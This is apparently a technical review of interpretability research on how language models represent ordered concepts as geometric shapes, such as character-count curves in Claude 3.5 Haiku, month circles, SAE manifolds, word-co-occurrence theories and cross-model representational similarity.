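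They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the averages, which lay in order along a twisting curve. Todd and colleagues later found a similar curve in Llama. A weighted sum of activations can rise steadily along a curve that also bends in other directions, which is how a linear probe on Haiku can predict the count with an R² of 0.985. This makes the curve easy to mistake for a straight line.

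Haiku uses this curve. Ablating the six dimensions did much damage only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count within those dimensions. They also used their account to construct an illusion. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt, without changing the length of the line, diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

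### Why the curve ripples

A model could separate the 150 counts perfectly by giving each its own direction, at right angles to the rest, but this would use 150 dimensions. Placing all the counts along one direction would either crowd neighbouring counts together or require activations of very different lengths, and normalisation makes differences in length unreliable.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. It keeps each count similar to its neighbours and dissimilar to the others, as far as the space allows. The twelve hours of a clock show what happens. Give hour h the five coordinates

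(1, √2·cos(30°·h), √2·sin(30°·h), √2·cos(60°·h), √2·sin(60°·h)) / √5

The first cosine and sine go round once in twelve hours, and the second pair goes round twice. Every vector has length one. The cosine similarity between 12 o'clock and the later hours is then:

| Hour | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Five coordinates | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

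With five coordinates, the similarity drops faster at first, so neighbouring hours are easier to tell apart. But it then rises again, so 12 is more similar to 6 than to 3. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", and they found it in Haiku's activations, probes and dictionary directions for character counts. A narrower central peak requires faster waves, which bend the curve more sharply.

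Curves separate neighbouring counts better than a straight line does. For 150 evenly spaced points whose vectors have a length of at most one, neighbours are 0.013 apart on a straight line, 0.042 on a circle and 0.059 on the five-coordinate curve. Adding a third pair of waves to that curve raises the distance to 0.084. The curves also create some false similarity between distant counts, but attention largely suppresses it because the softmax that turns attention scores into weights favours the highest score.

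Ripples don't require anything specific to language. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points confined to a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. The researchers specified in advance which points should be similar, which in a language model may come from word statistics.

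Bending also lets later layers compute more from an activation. A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can peak at counts near 45 if the counts lie along a suitable curve, but along a straight line it can only rise or fall steadily. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) illustrates this with a curve whose coordinates include z, z² and higher powers of a quantity z. A weighted sum of those coordinates can compute any polynomial in z up to the highest power.

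### Rotating one curve against another

Haiku represents the line width on a second curve, found at the line-break tokens. It has to compare the two curves to detect that a line is nearly full.

An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying the activations of the current and earlier tokens by learned matrices, then taking the dot product of the results. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the count and width curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The score for the previous line break therefore peaks when the current line is almost full, and the same rotation works for any width. If counts and widths lay on a single axis, the dot product would be the count times the width, so for a given width it would keep growing as the line got longer instead of peaking near the end.

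A single boundary head gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a curve for the number of characters remaining, and two components capture 92% of its variance. Near the end of the network, the activations for this number and for the length of the next word vary in directions almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

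Copying this curve would take more than matching its curvature. The boundary heads need a linear map that slides the curve along itself, and most sharply bent curves have no such map. Curves made of sines and cosines do, and Haiku's curve is close to one, since sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. A penalty that only pushed counts apart could produce a curve that no head can slide along itself.

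The curve also changes from layer to layer. In the first layer, each counting head adds a nearly straight piece, and the pieces sum to a curve. The next layer's heads make the estimate more precise, which increases the curvature and the ringing. A template that prescribed one curve for every layer would match only one stage.

### Ordered concepts that need less

Other ordered concepts don't always form such a curve. Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined several in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For the column of a table and the nesting depth of brackets, one component captured over 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation in Python code took two or three components. The order of magnitude of a number took four or five, and its averages showed no clear order, although probes could partly predict the magnitude.

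The result for brackets is weaker than it looks, because the single dimension in Gemma-2-2B mostly separates "no brackets" from "some brackets". Depths 2 to 10 had almost identical average activations, and only depth 0 stood apart. Bassi and Tomar tested only whether a probe could still read each concept after they altered the relevant directions, not whether the model's output changed.

A model can also represent a concept on a curve but compute with something simpler. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but patching along a single direction was enough to change the model's choice. An attention head copies the first number to the second number's token, where the two lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in two layers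 then compute which is larger. The result encodes the larger number's position rather than its value. Patching from a comparison of 60 and 10 into one of 3 and 10 therefore makes the model answer 3, because it now treats the first number as the larger.

The two tasks may differ because "which is larger?" needs only a quantity that rises steadily, whereas "is the line almost full?" needs a response that peaks. Haiku's final comparison, between the space left and the length of the next word, also uses perpendicular directions with little curvature. Still, two tasks in two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

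### Scoring rival shapes

Most of these studies look for one shape at a time. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare several for the same concept. The researcher expresses each hypothesis as a distance d between labels. If 0 is 1 January and 1 is 31 December, the two days are 0 apart on a circle, 1 apart on a line and 2 apart at the ends of a semicircle. The method then looks for a linear map W from activations x to three dimensions that minimises

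Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

where y is the label and the sum runs over all pairs. In practice, it lays out the labels in the ideal shape and fits a regression to their positions, which is quicker. The error in distances on new examples, divided by their overall size, is called the stress, S. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

Their prompts describe three people, each with a time expression, and end in a question. They tried seven shapes on eight versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, these shapes scored best:

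| Expression | Question | Best shape | Models, of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first? | Circle | 7 |
| Date | Who did it in a given season? | Separate clusters | 8 |
| Duration | Whose event ends first? | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| Frequency, such as "every day" | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| Historical event | Who is oldest? | Semicircle | 6 |
| Clock time | Who was last? | Circle | 7 |
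| Clock time | Who did it in a given part of the day? | Separate clusters | 8 |

The models agree closely on which shape fits best, but that shape's lead is often small. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27 and the semicircle 2.15, although only the circle puts December next to January. Repeated resampling showed that this small lead was statistically reliable. Shuffling the labels lowered most scores sharply, but the score for clock times in Qwen fell by only 0.07. That circle therefore has little support at the last token, though it was clear at the token for the time itself. The labels for durations and frequencies were also spaced roughly logarithmically, which Tiblias and colleagues warn could have produced the logarithmic lines.

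A good score also doesn't prove that activations have the shape in question, since the linear map W can stretch and skew them. If the four seasons form well-separated groups, W can move them into almost any arrangement, and every shape except one variant of the circle scored highly. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model sorts dates into seasons than that it places the seasons at the corners of a tetrahedron. Still, the same dates form an ordered shape under one question and groups under another, and a template tied to the word "date" would not capture that difference.

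The best-fitting shapes come from the layer with the best fit, so they are better evidence about stability across models than across layers. In the early layers, the structure was clearest at the date token. In deeper layers, it weakened at that token and appeared, with a poorer fit, at the end of the prompt and in the answer.

It is unclear how much the shape itself affects performance. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to a two-dimensional subspace at the date's token in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, while noise in a random subspace of the same size had no detectable effect. The model therefore needs information in that subspace, but the test can't isolate the effect of the shape, because noise destroys both. In the three Llama models that beat chance, better-fitting shapes went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.51). That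 figure pools different tasks, though, and differences between them may explain part of the correlation, since the season and part-of-day questions had both high fit scores for almost any shape and relatively high accuracy. On dates alone, the 3-billion and 8-billion Llama models had nearly equal fit scores, 2.50 and 2.48, yet answered 81% and 39% of the questions correctly. Todd and colleagues tested the effect of shape more directly by training a model toward a cleaner version of their helix, but most of the improvement came from other sources.

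### What distance along a curve means

A shape hypothesis must also specify how far apart the values should be. Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, that small changes in value produce small changes in direction, and that the cosine similarity between the directions of nearby values depends only on the distance between those values.

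If two values are a small distance δ apart, their cosine similarity is then about 1 − kδ², for some constant k. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, which gives 2kδ². The step between the vectors therefore has length √(2k)·δ. Adding up many small steps gives

length along the curve = √(2k) × distance between the values

So distances along the curve match distances in the concept, up to a change of units, but straight-line distances between far-apart points may not. On the rippled clock, for example, 6 is closer to 12 in a straight line than 3 is, even though it is farther around the clock.

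Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The years lay on the curve in almost perfect order, with recent years spaced further apart. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the spacing fitted the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1909. They tried the logarithm only after equal spacing had failed, so the logarithmic fit needs testing on other models. Haiku's character counts are similarly distorted, with coarser resolution at higher counts, so a template with evenly spaced values would be wrong in both cases.

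The circular distance fitted dates of the year well, with a correlation of 0.97, but colours only weakly. Both results came from an OpenAI model that embeds whole texts, so they don't show how a language model represents dates or colours when it makes a prediction. The method also needs a researcher to propose a distance, which is hard for something like emotions. Simple distances fitted only after a projection to a few dimensions, and the discarded components often had clear structure too.

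### How an SAE divides a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted nine concepts at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They describe temperature, age and the formality of a text as lines, years as a helix, and places as a branching tree. Colours form a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness along the other dimension.

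They steered five of the concepts by moving activations in short steps through the average activations for successive values. After a sentence about the temperature outside, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly as the activation moved along the curve. This shows that the model uses position on the curve. Testing whether the bends matter would require comparing this path with a direct one between distant values, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for weekdays.

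An SAE can cover such a shape in three ways. In compact capture, a small fixed group of directions acts as a coordinate system for the whole shape. In shattering, each direction covers its own stretch and is inactive elsewhere. Dilution is in between, with many partly overlapping directions. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, helices and other known shapes, and found that the outcome depended on how many directions the SAE could use at once. Compact capture was best when that number was about four, the number of shapes in each mixture.

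Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports dilution across five SAE designs on Llama's activations. Among the directions for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. On the temperature curve, a direction labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was at one end and a direction for extreme heat was at the other.

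Grouping SAE directions by similarity, as Engels and colleagues did to find the weekdays, can fail because the directions that form one shape may be quite different from each other. Bhalla and colleagues compared five grouping methods on only nine directions, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Similarity of direction did not separate the concepts, but two measures of which directions are active together did. One of these, the Ising model, estimates how strongly each pair of directions promotes or excludes each other after accounting for the rest. A search with this model recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found an unexpected shape for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard the search as a workaround until better tools exist.

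Bhalla and colleagues also considered dictionaries of points, which describe an activation as a weighted average of points, like a position in a simplex. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a colour, each dictionary point has to represent a combination, such as Monday with red. Averaging that point with the one for Thursday and blue mixes the weekdays and the colours at once. They prove that if the two shapes lie at right angles and the colours stay away from zero, no point of a good dictionary can lie close to the weekday shape alone. They suggest a separate simplex for each feature, much like the side-by-side blocks that Shai and colleagues' transformers learned.

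### The shapes compared

In the table below, "dimensions" means the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which can be more than the number needed to specify a value. The second-to-last column shows whether an intervention changed the model's output.

| Concept | Shape | Dimensions | Model | Causal use shown? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in a line | Rippled curve | 6 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Gurnee and colleagues |
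| Characters remaining | Curve | 2 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Numbers in a comparison | Curve | 1 used | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | For one direction, not the curve | Hindupur and colleagues |
| Indentation | Ordered points | 2–3 | Gemma-2, Qwen3-4B | Not tested | Bassi and Tomar |
| Dates | Circle | 2 | Seven of eight models | In one model, by adding noise | Tiblias and colleagues |
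| Durations | Logarithmic line | 1 | Eight models | Not tested | Tiblias and colleagues |
| Cities | Sphere | 3 | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | Not tested | Tiblias and colleagues |
| Years | Unevenly spaced curve | At least 3 | GPT-2 small | Not tested | Modell and colleagues |
| Years | Helix | 3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Colours | Bowl-shaped surface | 3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Bhalla and colleagues |
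| Temperature, age | Line | Not stated | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Weekdays | Circle | 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Mean of a list of numbers | Curve | Not stated | Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | Sarfati and colleagues |

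## How word statistics determine the shape of a concept

The best-developed explanation for the circle of months and the rippled curve of years is that each shape reflects how often the words for a concept appear near one another in text. Karkada and colleagues derived this mathematically for a very simple kind of language model, and later papers extended the argument to musical chords, stars and hierarchies of concepts.

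### A table of word pairs

The argument starts with counting. P_i is the share of the text that consists of word i. P_ij is the probability that two words picked from the same short window, 16 words in either direction, are i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix records how far each pair departs from this:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

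An entry lies between −2 and 2 and is zero for unrelated words. It is 0.67 for two words that appear together twice as often as expected by chance, and −0.67 for two that appear together half as often as expected.

The simple model is word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, its embedding, whatever the context. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often occur near each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. Karkada and others had shown in 2025 that the dot product of two trained vectors comes out close to M_ij. The embeddings therefore depend on the eigenvectors of the matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix merely rescales when it multiplies the list, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. The position of a word along the nth component is

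√λ_n × (the word's entry in the nth eigenvector)

and the components with the largest eigenvalues come first. If the embeddings have enough coordinates, the block of the matrix for twelve months is all it takes to work out the shape of the months.

### From a repeating table to a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that M_ij depends only on the distance between two words along the concept. January and February should then score the same as November and December. Four seasons with invented values are enough to show what follows:

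```
           spring  summer  autumn  winter
spring      1       0.4     0.1     0.4
summer      0.4     1       0.4     0.1
autumn      0.1     0.4     1       0.4
winter      0.4     0.1     0.4     1
```

Each row is the row above it, moved one place to the right. Multiplying the table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. Moving the list along by one season gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which must have the same eigenvalue because shifting every season by one leaves the table unchanged. Scaling both lists to length one and multiplying by √0.9 places the seasons in order on a circle, with spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67).

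Two eigenvectors remain. The first, (1, 1, 1, 1), has the same value for every season, so PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The second, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.3. It slightly raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle.

With twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves. Let C(d) be the matrix entry for months d apart, and give month m the number cos θ, where θ = 30° × k × m and k is the number of cycles per year. The matrix replaces each month's number with a weighted sum over all the months. The months d places before and d places after have the same weight, and together they contribute C(d) times

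cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ) = 2 cos φ × cos θ

with φ = 30° × k × d. The factor 2 cos φ is the same for every month, so the wave keeps its form and only its height changes. Adding up all the distances gives the eigenvalue:

λ_k = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(30°k) + … + C(5) cos(150°k)] + C(6) cos(180°k)

For k from 1 to 5, the cosine and sine waves with the same k have the same eigenvalue, λ_k, and together they place the months on a circle of radius √(λ_k/6).

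A slow wave gives neighbouring months similar numbers. Since neighbouring months also co-occur most often, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, and the first two components show a single loop around the year. The faster waves add the saddle and finer bends. The derivation doesn't require the model to do calendar arithmetic, which fits the finding that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers.

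The same algebra gives a simplex if every pair of words in a family co-occurs equally often. All the waves are then equally strong, so the words are at the corners of the simplex, each the same distance from all the others. Whether a family forms a circle or a simplex depends on whether some pairs co-occur more often than others.

### Why years ripple

Years don't wrap around, so there is no reason for 2020 to appear near 1700. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for co-occurrence that falls off exponentially with distance. The components are still waves, but they no longer come in equal pairs or go through a whole number of cycles.

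Suppose the matrix entry falls to 37% of its maximum over half the range of years. The first three waves then complete 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles across the full range, with relative strengths of 1, 0.66 and 0.45. The first wave rises over most of the range. The second is high in the middle and low towards the ends, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe shape. The third and later waves add the ripples.

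Karkada and colleagues include the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku among the shapes this explains. The mathematics applies to any set of items whose similarity depends only on the distance between them. But a count of 42 characters is not a word in the text, so word-pair statistics can't be the direct source of that curve.

### The fit to real models

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Co-occurrence between months, and between years, did depend mainly on how far apart they were, and fell off roughly exponentially with distance. The predicted curves closely resembled those in the word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer that the theorems don't cover. A two-dimensional version, in which co-occurrence depends on the distance between US states, also reproduced the main components for the states.

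This comparison is mostly visual. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size. The simple version of the theory assumes that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive.

Several of the misfits have identifiable causes, which is better evidence for the theory than a close fit alone:

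- The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about them make those years unlike their neighbours.
- "May" is out of place on the circle because it is also a verb. In Gemma the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.
- Gemma splits years into digits, so years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

In the most informative test, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence of how the months relate to one another. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in practice they set every month–month entry of the matrix to zero, as if the months were unrelated. Embeddings with 1,000 coordinates still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the similarities between months were close to the original values of those entries.

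The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more with December than with August, and "beach", which does the reverse. The twelve months plus ten such seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, but using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead left the months in no clear order. When many words vary with the time of year, they give the seasonal waves large eigenvalues, and changing 144 entries barely affects those eigenvalues. This depends on the embeddings having a limited number of coordinates, because embeddings with a coordinate for every word in the vocabulary could reproduce the zeros.

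A concept's shape is therefore hard to remove by filtering the training text, and a circle imposed on the months alone would cover only part of what the model arranges by season.

### Chords, stars and trees

Moving every month along by one is a symmetry, a rearrangement of the words that leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. A collection of rearrangements that contains all their combinations and reversals is called a group. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, proved that each group allows only certain basic patterns, called its irreducible representations, and that the embeddings consist of these. For a cycle of twelve, the patterns are the waves above. The corpus determines how strong each pattern is.

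They tested three families of words. The match in the table is the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions, after rotating one set to fit the other. The last column gives the match when the labels are shuffled.

| Words | Symmetry | Source of the positions | Match | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Shifts along the calendar | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
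| 24 chords | Transposition and inversion | 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 188 celestial objects | Rotations of the sky | Activations of Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 39 celestial objects | Rotations of the sky | Four old astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |

For the months, Storan and colleagues had to separate the month of May from the verb "may", which left only 3,129 of 19,115 occurrences. Without this step the match was 0.90. After it, the interval between two months explained 87% of the variance in the matrix. In a perfectly symmetric corpus, the two eigenvalues of each circle would be equal. Here they were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, so the real shape is slightly oval.

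The chords are the twelve major and twelve minor triads. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones. Inversion mirrors the notes, which turns major chords into minor ones. If neither operation changed the statistics, 19 numbers would describe the whole 24-by-24 matrix. In the actual matrix, those 19 numbers explained 82.2% of the variance. Assuming only that transposition leaves the statistics unchanged requires 26 numbers, which explained only slightly more, 83.0%.

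Storan and colleagues draw this symmetry as a twelve-sided prism, with the major chords around one face and the minor chords around the other. In the embeddings, the component that would separate the two faces is weak, so the prism is nearly flat and the chords form two interleaved rings in nearly the same plane.

The order of chords around the rings reflects the corpus. The symmetry allows five kinds of ring, on which a step of one semitone turns a chord by 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° or 150°. In Bach, the 150° ring is the strongest. It places C and C sharp far apart but makes C and G, which are seven semitones apart, neighbours, because 7 × 150° is 30° short of three full turns. This is the circle of fifths, which music theorists have long used to describe related keys. The same rings appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, with a match of 0.91, although Storan and colleagues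 chose the layer where the pattern was strong.

### A sphere with overtones

The celestial objects come from *Sky sphere representation in language models*, an earlier paper in which Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear fit to the leading components of the activations predicted the sky positions of objects left out of the fit. The best results explained 65% to 85% of the variance, with typical errors of 12° to 21°. Berdnikov and Liokumovich described the shape as a sphere and asked whether word co-occurrence could explain it.

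Storan and colleagues answered by reanalysing the same activations. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the components should be spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of waves. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z, and plotting them gives the sphere. The five harmonics of degree 2, such as xy and x² − y², and the seven of degree 3 vary faster across the sky. They correspond to the faster waves that bend the circle of months.

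The higher harmonics appeared in Mistral Large 2, where degree 1 dominated the first few components, followed by degree 2 and then degree 3. Four other models showed a similar order. The match for degree 2 was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. The plain sphere is therefore only the most prominent part of a shape that curves through more dimensions. The symmetry is rougher than for months or chords, since the angle between two objects explained only about half the variance in their similarity.

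The link to text is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence already correlated with closeness in the sky, so finding degree 1 harmonics in those four is less surprising. For degree 2, the match was 0.39, just above the 0.35 that the top 5% of shuffled versions reached. In simulations, a corpus 32 to 64 times larger would match the sky as well as Mistral's activations do. A large model may well have been trained on that much stargazing text, but this is an extrapolation.

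The same explanation applies to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that links words from specific to general, such as "owl", "bird" and "animal". Words closer together in its tree co-occur more often. In an idealised tree, swapping two branches of the same form leaves these statistics unchanged. The leading components should therefore separate the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and later components should separate narrower ones, such as birds and fish or flowers and trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in word embeddings and in the read-out directions of Gemma 2B.

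### When overlap between features helps

Word2vec learns directly from word pairs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained the circle of months from superposition instead. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text, then trained a network to compress this list into fewer coordinates and rebuild it. The network's last step sets negative values to zero.

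Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between directions can help when words are correlated, although researchers usually treat it as interference that the last step can filter out. For example, "December" raises the network's score for "Christmas", which is usually right. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel because their directions are spread around a circle. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the texts containing it.

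This arrangement depends on the network having fewer coordinates than features. In a test with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six coordinates. With six to ten it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each its own direction. In the Wikipedia network, the pattern among the months faded as the number of coordinates grew, while the Roman numerals stayed in order up to a higher number. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the correlated arrangement.

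In word2vec, extra coordinates only add faster waves. The difference probably comes from what each network is trained to reproduce. Word2vec has to match a table of word pairs, and the circle is part of that table. Prieto's network has to rebuild individual words, and it can do this perfectly with separate directions once there is room for them. The same corpus can therefore produce different shapes, depending on the training task and network size. Language models have thousands of coordinates and still form the circle, but they also have far more than 10,000 features to store.

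Some shapes need no correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and a probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encoded the map left accuracy at 93%, while removing them cut it to 22%. The shape came from the calculation the task required, as do the circles in networks trained on modular addition, so a table of word pairs would not have predicted either.

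### What pair counts leave out

Belief states are an even clearer counterexample. In the Random-Random-XOR process, every third bit records whether the two before it differ. Any two bits are statistically independent, and a pattern appears only in all three together. The co-occurrence matrix would therefore be all zeros and predict no shape, yet the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on this process formed a belief geometry. Tracking a hidden state can depend on combinations of three or more tokens, which pair counts do not record.

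The theory also gives each word a single position, whereas in a language model that position changes from layer to layer. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the average attention from each kind of token to each other kind. These averages, together with the input embeddings and the model's weights, were enough to predict how a token's average activation changes through the layers in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. A version built from word co-occurrence was less accurate.

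Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention in three Pythia models with its averages. This made no difference to the loss early in training, but it did later, as the models began to rely on the particular context. Pair statistics may therefore fit a model early in training better than a fully trained one. Context also matters for the stars, whose sphere almost vanished from the leading components when Berdnikov and Liokumovich used prompts that weren't about closeness in the sky.

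### Predicting a template from a corpus

Within these limits, a designer could work out a template before training any model. The designer would count how often the words for a concept occur together, average the matrix entries that a proposed symmetry makes equal, and check how much of the matrix the averages explain. The eigenvectors then give a target position for each word. For the months in Storan and colleagues' corpus, the second circle has about two-thirds the radius of the first, so a template with only a flat circle would omit a large part of the predicted shape.

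A good guess at the symmetry also reduces the amount of text needed. With 12 chorales, the symmetric version predicted the chord positions in other chorales with a cosine similarity of 0.89. The raw counts needed about 50 chorales to do as well.

Choosing the text is harder. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia that produced the circle of months, how often star names appeared together had almost no correlation (0.01) with how close the stars are in the sky, although the sample was 130 times as large as the four astronomy books. Many star names have other meanings that are more common in general text. A designer would have to know which part of the training data shapes each concept.

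The prediction also covers only the positions of the words themselves, not the gaps between them, which Gupta and colleagues found nearly empty for weekdays. It does not give one geometry for a whole model either, because months, chords, stars and animals each need their own count, symmetry and template.

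## Whether different models arrive at the same geometry

If word statistics shape the circle of months, any model trained on similar text should form a similar circle. A template copied from one model is generally useful only if other models do form similar circles. Most researchers have tested a broader claim, that different models arrange all their inputs similarly, and their results depend heavily on how they define similarity.

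### Three kinds of agreement

Two models can agree about:

- neighbours: each input has the same other inputs closest to it in both models, whatever the distances are;
- distances: all the distances between inputs match, once one model's space has been rotated and rescaled;
- the shape of a concept: the points for one concept, such as the twelve months, form the same figure in both models, even if the models arrange everything else differently.

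A template doesn't constrain inputs unrelated to its concept, so models only need to agree on the shape of that concept. They don't have to store the shape along the same directions, because the designer chooses the directions. Oskin found that separately trained models rarely share them.

If all distances were the same in two models, every concept would have the same shape in both. If only the neighbours were the same, the months would keep their order, but their loop could be round in one model and flattened in the other. In practice, researchers average the score over about a thousand mixed inputs, so neither a high nor a low score establishes whether the months have the same shape in both models.

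### Two ways to measure similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures agreement about distances. For each model, it takes the activations for the same n inputs, subtracts their average, and calculates the dot product of every pair. This gives two n-by-n tables, K and L, which CKA compares entry by entry:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating the activations doesn't change their dot products, and scaling them all equally multiplies every dot product by the same number, so neither affects the score. The models can also have different widths, because both tables are n by n.

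Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. It does not account for how far away those neighbours are.

Four invented models of the seasons show the difference:

| Model | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | CKA with A | Overlap with A (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
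| B: larger circle, rotated | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| C: stretched | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) | 0.86 | 1 |
| D: summer and autumn swapped | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In model A, a season's dot product is 1 with itself, 0 with either neighbour and −1 with the opposite season. In model B, these values double to 2, 0 and −2, so CKA is 16/√(8 × 32) = 1 and the two circles count as identical. In model C, each season has the same neighbours but the distances are different, and only CKA detects that difference.

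Model D's score of 0.5 is below the chance average. Assigning the four seasons to A's four points at random gives an average of 0.67 on both measures, so raw scores are hard to interpret without that baseline.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and a good enough model of either will recover the structure of those events.

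The first test compared each image's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs across 78 vision models. Models that solved more of 19 standard tasks agreed more on these neighbours. Weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

Huh and colleagues then gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and compared the two. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest overlap was only 0.16, where chance gives about 0.01 and perfect agreement gives 1. They leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

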